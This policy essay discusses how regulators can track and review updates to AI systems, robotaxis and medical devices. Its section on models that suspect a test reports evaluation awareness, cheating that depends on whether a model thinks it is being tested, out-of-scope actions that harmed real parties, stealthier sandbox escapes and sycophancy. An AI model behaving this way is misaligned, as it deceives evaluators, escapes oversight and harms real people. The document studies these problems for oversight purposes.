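A company can use regression tests to support its limit on the harm from an update. It runs the old and new versions on the same cases and checks whether anything has got worse. Suppose it has 10,000 difficult traffic scenes, recorded on the road and rebuilt in simulation. The old version fails in 100 of them and the new one in 110. The new version's failure rate is 1.1 times the old one's, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.4. For scenes of this kind, the company has good evidence that the update did not double the danger.

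The evidence applies only to those scenes, which come from situations that caused trouble in the past. Retrained software may fail in new situations. The company may also tune each version until it does well on the same 10,000 scenes. IMVARIA would face the same risk if it kept testing its lung software on the same 300 patients. Testing on scenes the engineers have not seen would help with both problems.

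Simulation is most useful for events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. If all 10,000 simulated crossings in the earlier example ended safely, the manufacturer could put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the risk of hitting the child. A real car might take years to meet that many children stepping into the road. But the bound applies only to the simulated crossings. If the simulated camera images are clearer than those taken through a wet windscreen, another million runs will not correct the error. The manufacturer can check for such errors by simulating events its cars have already experienced and comparing the results.

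Waymo has not driven enough miles to measure its death rate reliably, so it has used simulation to study fatal crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, since none of those could appear in a set of human crashes.

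Waymo tests each new configuration against acceptance criteria before release and makes the wider argument in its safety case. It uses its road record to check whether that process has worked, not to prove that a new release is safe enough. A regulator could do the same, relying on fresh tests for the new version and treating the miles driven by earlier versions as evidence that the company's tests have predicted real performance well.

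### Models that suspect a test

A frontier model, unlike a car, may behave differently if it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

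A clean test result is hard to interpret if the model often wondered whether it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on how often it misbehaves. If the model wondered about being tested in 960 of those runs, a sceptic could argue that only the other 40 resemble ordinary use, which would raise the bound to about 7%. The fair answer lies between the two and depends on how much the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. A model may consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave normally.

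Even in the 40 runs, the system may have suspected that it was being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 found that the model did not always put its awareness of tests into words. For later models, Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is cheema's main complaint.

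A small outside experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that models could complete by cheating. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two versions came out about ten weeks apart, so if the result holds up, a regulator could not measure the effect of awareness on one version and use it to correct the results for the next.

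Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In a 2026 AISI cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident for AISI by re-creating it in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people involved were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

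Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. A model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation could make the same mistake while working for a customer. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

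Tests can also misjudge capability. If a model cheats, its score may exaggerate what it can do, and AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a minimum. A score may be too low if customers later give the model better tools or more time than the testers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that tests before deployment increasingly failed to reflect how systems behaved in real use, according to Briefly's summary, *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

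### From one Mythos version to the next

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's pre-release tests, reports cybersecurity results that matched or exceeded those of Mythos 5, and mixed results on its standard tests of harmful requests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding software flaws but less likely to try to break out of its test environment. But AISI found that when it did try, it was better at escaping unnoticed. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, 45% of the attempts it actually carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for models AISI had tested before, according to 凤凰网. The lower likelihood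 of trying to escape therefore does not show that the new version is easier to contain.

An update can also make a model safer against some kinds of misuse and less safe against others. Opus 5.5, from a different line of models, handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). A regulator that carried over a single overall score would miss both changes.

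Updates also change the safeguards around a model. In early tests, the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, stopped 55% fewer requests than before. Anthropic says they protect as well as the previous model's safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Both could be true if the old safeguards blocked many harmless requests. But evidence that the old classifiers resisted attack does not show that the new ones do, so someone has to test the new ones by attacking them.

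Outside testers can't always repeat their work. According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out of testing one of its models. The nearest independent evidence of that kind was then AISI's findings on Mythos 5, although the model had changed. In an early post, AISI called testing at intervals throughout a system's life more sophisticated than testing it once. Repeated testing would need more capacity than evaluators now have. The pace of development and the cost of computing already strain their capacity, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

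Old results can still be useful after an update. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The reason was a set of incidents that had come to light in cybersecurity tests. It therefore counted evidence about earlier models against the new one. This is sensible because a fault in one version may well persist in the next unless the developer shows that it has fixed the cause.

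Relying on old evidence for reassurance is riskier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like a safety case, with numbered claims and supporting arguments. One argument is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden faults unlikely in the current ones. The report's listed limitations include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. Either would weaken the argument.

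To give old results a definite weight, as in the example of the three car versions, Anthropic would need evidence that a new version is at most, say, twice as likely to misbehave as the last. It could run the same tests on both. But if the new version is better at recognising tests, it may look safer than it is, and Anthropic would then give the old results too much weight. A carmaker does not have this problem when it replays traffic scenes.

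Records of how models behave in real use would avoid some of it, provided that monitors can detect misbehaviour, which is becoming less certain. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

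## Which approach notices changed capability, and at what cost

A regulator can discount old evidence after an update only if it knows the software has changed. Listing versions and reviewing every update in advance are the surest ways to find out, but they can keep faulty software in use while a fix awaits approval. The other arrangements are quicker or cheaper but can miss important updates.

### What triggers a review, and what escapes

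| Arrangement | What makes the regulator look | Who judges whether a change is material | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of model names | A new name, a complaint or an accident | Nobody | Every update under the old name |
| List of versions | A new version number | Nobody, because every new version counts | Changes made without a new number, or outside the listed software |
| Authorisation with a duty to notify | The developer's notice | The developer, unless the regulator checks later | Changes the developer wrongly considers minor |
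| Prior review of every update | Every application | The regulator | Faults that the reviewers' tests miss |
| Approved change plan | A change outside the plan, or a failed test | The regulator in advance, then the developer when it applies the plan | Harm that the agreed tests do not measure |

A list that approves exact versions can exclude urgent fixes. US federal agencies that need cryptography must use modules that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has validated, and NIST's list gives the exact version of each one. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), when a vendor patches a security hole, the old version keeps its validation and the patched version has none. A buyer who followed the list strictly would therefore choose the version with the known hole. NIST recommends installing the patch anyway and seeking an expedited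 validation afterwards.

A version list also depends on what the number covers. The RXSWIN in vehicle type approval, for example, changes only when the approval does.

A duty to notify works better if the company has to commit itself in advance. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company must list the foreseeable conditions in which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold. Officials can challenge a gap in the list before anything goes wrong. If a listed condition occurs, the company has grounds to update its model report. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, so the Office may learn of a deliberate change about a week after release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report straight away.

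Few regulators review every update in advance. China comes close with its rule on automated-driving functions. So does the FDA with high-risk medical devices, whose makers must submit even many manufacturing changes.

The EU plans to combine prior assessment with change plans for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" makes a system legally new, and the provider must have it assessed again. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose, so planned retraining does not count. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

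The definition could cover a lot of routine maintenance. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists operating system and software library upgrades, new data sources and new alert thresholds among the changes that may require another assessment, depending on their effects. A provider has to work out those effects before it knows whether the rule applies.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a routine update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

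OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited the flattery.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured flattery. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

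The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting less than a week could reach many of them.

None of the five arrangements would clearly have prevented this. A list of model names would not have revealed the update, because GPT-4o kept its name. Under a duty to notify, OpenAI might not have reported a change it considered subtle. Under a version list or a rule of prior review, officials would have examined the update, but they would have seen good test scores and favourable user ratings. A careful official might have asked about the testers' doubts. Under a change plan, the update would probably have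 passed unless the regulator had included a test for flattery.

Public use revealed the problem within three days. A regulator could have learned of it almost as quickly if OpenAI had been required to report every rollback. Such a requirement would leave little room for argument, because a company knows when it has withdrawn an update, even if it can disagree in good faith about whether a change is material.

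OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. The new tests look for a fault the company now knows about. The second promise may help with unfamiliar faults, but only if managers are willing to delay a release because a few testers are uneasy.

### When capability changes without an update

OpenAI also found that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This change in use made flattery from the same model more dangerous, because an over-agreeable answer matters more to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone choosing an essay title.

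New surroundings can also change how well a system performs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. They measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on scans from a hospital in Maryland scored about 0.84 there but, with no change to the software, 0.65 on scans from a hospital in Boston.

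Retraining on 5,000 Boston scans raised the model's score in Boston to 0.88 but lowered its score in Maryland to 0.69. A regulator that approved the retrained model for both hospitals would have improved performance in Boston and worsened it in Maryland. An approval that names the hospital, or requires a local test before use, would address changes in performance from both moving the model to another hospital and retraining it.

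A customer can also give an unchanged model new abilities by connecting it to other software. A chatbot that could only discuss invoices can pay them once it has access to a company's bank account. The EU Code deals with this better than a rule triggered by new software versions, because the Code can also require an updated report when a model gets new tools or new uses. But the company that made the model may not know what its customers have connected to it.

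The Code's six-monthly updates could catch gradual changes. A company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last one, but it has to check for changes to show this.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to say what counts as an update, because an agent may store what it learns from one job and act differently in the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that behaviour the provider anticipated is not a substantial modification, while continued learning after deployment may be one. Unless the provider defines how far an agent's state may change, nobody can measure whether the agent has passed that limit. A provider could, for instance, declare which memories and tools the agent may acquire and report anything beyond them as a change.

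When a regulator has no warning of a change, incident reports may be the first evidence of it. The Code's deadlines, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. They start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly has longer after the incident to report it. A regulator can also act on what a system does without tracing the cause to an update, as California did when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving.

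### How many rides happen before the regulator knows

The cost of finding out late depends on how often the developer makes important changes and how many people use the system in the meantime. A rough measure is:

unreviewed use = updates a year × share that are material × days until the regulator knows × uses a day

Suppose a robotaxi company gives 70,000 rides a day and releases 24 updates a year, 10% of them material. These inputs are illustrative, though the number of rides is close to Waymo's in November 2026. If the regulator takes 45 days to learn of each material update, the company gives 24 × 0.1 × 45 × 70,000, or 7.56 million, rides a year before the regulator knows of the change. That is about 30% of its annual rides. With a five-day lag, the figure falls to 0.84 million.

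| Updates a year | Share material | Rides with a 45-day lag | Rides with a 5-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5% | 3.78 million | 0.42 million |
| 24 | 10% | 7.56 million | 0.84 million |
| 24 | 20% | 15.12 million | 1.68 million |
| 52 | 10% | 16.38 million | 1.82 million |

Nobody knows in advance what share of updates will be material, and developers and regulators may disagree about it afterwards. But the regulator can shorten the lag without resolving that disagreement, for example by requiring a brief notice of every release. When changes are frequent, the measure can count a ride more than once, because the car may have several changes that the regulator does not know about.

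Prior review reduces these figures to zero, but it delays repairs as well as new features. If six of the year's updates fix safety faults and review delays each by 30 days, then 6 × 30 × 70,000 = 12.6 million rides run on software with known flaws. That is more than the number of unreviewed rides under the 45-day lag. The figure would fall to 4.2 million if the delay were ten days, or if there were two such fixes a year instead of six.

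The number of rides a day appears on both sides, so it does not affect the comparison. With 2.4 material updates and six safety fixes a year, the two totals are equal when:

2.4 × lag = 6 × delay

Prior review produces a smaller total than a 45-day lag as long as it delays fixes by less than 18 days. Compared with notice within five days, the limit is two days. These limits assume that reviewers catch every harmful update. If they caught only half, the limits would fall to nine days and one day.

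Counting rides also treats them all as equally risky. Most material updates probably improve a car's driving. If one in four updates made the driving worse, only 1.89 million of the 7.56 million rides would be on worse software. All 12.6 million delayed rides would be on software with a known flaw, but the flaw might appear only in a rare situation that the company could avoid by keeping its cars off a certain road. A regulator would need estimates of harm per ride to choose between the two totals.

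The best answer to the delay is to let developers install safety fixes first and seek review afterwards. FedRAMP (2025), the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, generally prefers patched but unvalidated encryption software to validated software with known vulnerabilities. Providers that do this must show that updated major versions go to NIST's validation programme within six months of release.

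With such an exception, the 12.6 million rides in the robotaxi example would still happen, but they would run on repairs that officials had not yet reviewed instead of on software with known flaws. This is usually better, but a developer could add a new capability to the same release and call it a fix. The exception should therefore cover only the repair, and officials should check what else changed when they later review the release.

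### Developers who avoid a review

Few makers of medical AI report retraining their devices, perhaps because significant updates need a new decision from the regulator. Wu and colleagues examined 416 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2023. They found that the FDA had also authorised updates to 101 of them, most often because the maker had added a new task. Makers reported retraining only six devices on new data. The median time from one authorisation to the next was 17 months.

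Re-review is unlikely to be the only reason. Makers must also pay for new data, expert labelling and computing power, and a new function may bring in more customers than a modest gain in accuracy. The study relied on FDA authorisation documents, so it would have missed any retraining that makers considered too minor to submit. It also predates the FDA's final guidance on change plans.

Developers can also update a system in ways that avoid triggering a review. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that obeys the wording of a law while undermining its purpose. It cites Chrysler, which imported one model as a passenger car to pay less tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules. An AI company might similarly change a model's instructions to avoid the review that retraining would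 require, even if both changes had the same effect on users.

Companies could also avoid approval by splitting an update into smaller ones. If California's vehicle regulator counted each increase in top speed separately, two increases of 10 mph would each stay below the 15 mph that requires approval. Successive modifications can each stay below the EU's computing threshold in the same way. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act like this, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

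The best defence against splitting is to compare each new version with the last one officials reviewed. The second speed increase would then count as 20 mph and need approval. It is harder to stop developers from choosing a method the rule does not mention, but they can less easily avoid a trigger based on what the system can do than one based on how they changed it.

### When reviewed changes add up

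Individual reviews can also miss the combined effect of many changes. From 1979 to 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications for implanted electronic heart devices and 5,829 supplements for later changes, according to *The wizard behind the curtain*. That is about 76 supplements for each original application.

Sprint Fidelis and Riata, two models of wire that connect a defibrillator to the heart, reached patients through supplements to device approvals first granted in the mid-1990s. Each approval had at least 80 supplements by 2012. The makers recalled Sprint Fidelis in 2007 and Riata in 2011 because many of the wires failed. Investigators linked both models to multiple deaths.

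*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2019, which had more than 10,000 supplements between them. Makers recalled 97 of the devices. Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of the most serious class of recall.

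The changes may have caused some of the recalls, but the study cannot prove it. Doctors may use some devices more than others, which would give the makers of those devices more reasons to modify them and more opportunities to discover faults. Two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes, so the result applies only loosely to software updates.

The study shows that prior review can still treat most changes lightly. About 61% of the design changes went through the quicker route for minor changes, although faulty design was the most common cause of recalls. Only 1.2% of supplements were of the type that requires clinical data. A sensible response is to keep quick reviews for small changes but re-examine the whole product after a set number of changes or years.

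### Review queues

A regulator that promised to review every update would need many more staff than one that reviewed only material updates. If 20 developers each released 24 updates a year, and each review took one official two weeks, the reviews would take 960 working weeks a year, or about 21 officials working 46 weeks each. If only 10% of the updates were material and the regulator could reliably identify them, it would need about two officials to review them, plus staff to sort the updates.

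The queue for validating encryption software shows how a shortage of reviewers can cause delays. NIST acknowledges that vendors, laboratories and its own programme have too few people for the number and complexity of the modules. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process that September and estimated that the programme had about 15 people. According to SafeLogic's *What Happens on September 21, 2026*, the programme's share of the work took an average of 542 days under the newest standard, up from 367 under the previous one. SafeLogic sells help with validation, but it attributes these figures to the programme.

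Most of the delay can come from waiting for a review to start. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Amazon security module waited 301 days for review, and the review stage then took 25 days. A developer that released two updates a month would have about 20 more ready before officials began work on the first.

Automated tests and narrower reviews can shorten a queue, but officials then look at less of each product. Lawlor reports that the programme planned to review only selected aspects of some simpler modules, and hoped to have no queue by mid-2026. For frequent updates, a change plan may be a better use of officials' time, because they can examine the developer's tests once and then check a sample of the results.

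### Uneven treatment and stale entries

Individual decisions can also favour companies that apply later or already know the process. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data on medical devices and found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34% longer in approval than the first competitor to follow it. Stern estimated that the delay cost pioneers 7% of a product's expected lifetime revenue. Smaller developers were less likely to go first, according to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* (Smith School of Business).

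Unfamiliar technology does not fully explain the delay. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983, but some modified models given a new product code from 1998 onwards still took longer to approve. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that approval times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-coated stents and 5.5 months for stents used in blood vessels after the FDA published its criteria for those devices.

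Publishing the criteria is a good answer to the objection that case-by-case review treats applicants unequally, because newcomers can then prepare the same evidence as established companies and outsiders can compare decisions. The framework for American reviews of frontier models is secret, so it has neither advantage.

Later buyers and sellers get more even treatment under a list, but its entries go out of date. NIST moves a validation to a "historical" list when it is more than five years old or the rules have changed, and marks it as revoked if it is no longer valid. Buyers can therefore tell an old validation from a revoked one, which they could not do with a single list of names.

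Automatic expiry removes forgotten products from the list, but it can also remove sound products and keep recent ones that have become unsafe. It can create a rush when many entries expire together. Lawlor noted that every certificate under the older encryption standard was due to expire on 22 September 2026, which gave vendors a reason to join an already long queue. Staggered expiry dates would spread the work, and a power to suspend entries immediately would deal with products that need to be removed before their expiry date.

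### What research on approval delays found

Economists have tried to measure whether the information from stricter testing is worth the wait. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared heart stents in the United States, where approval required large trials, with those in the EU, where it often did not. European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it almost a year earlier. But FDA-approved stents had trials averaging 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for stents sold only in the EU, according to the two economists' article for LSE.

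Grennan and Town model the trade-off between better information and later, costlier access. Their results suggest that American requirements were close to the best possible level, and that more testing before sale would have increased the total benefit from stents in the EU by 3% to 7%. They advise caution in applying the result to other products.

By contrast, a 2023 brief on research by Parker Rogers, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents evidence that deregulating medical devices can make them safer, speed up innovation and help small firms. It estimates that lighter rules for 2,500 types of moderate-risk device might bring up to $55 billion a year in benefits, if the relationship Rogers found holds across all of them.

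Both findings can be right, because a stent is a high-risk implant whose quality doctors cannot judge by looking at it. Stricter testing is less valuable when a fault would do little harm or buyers would soon notice it. Both studies mainly concern whether a product can enter the market, so they do not show how long a regulator should hold back later updates to a product already in use. Grennan and Town also found that monitoring after sale could add to the benefits, and for software that changes every fortnight, monitoring may be the only way to gather evidence quickly enough.
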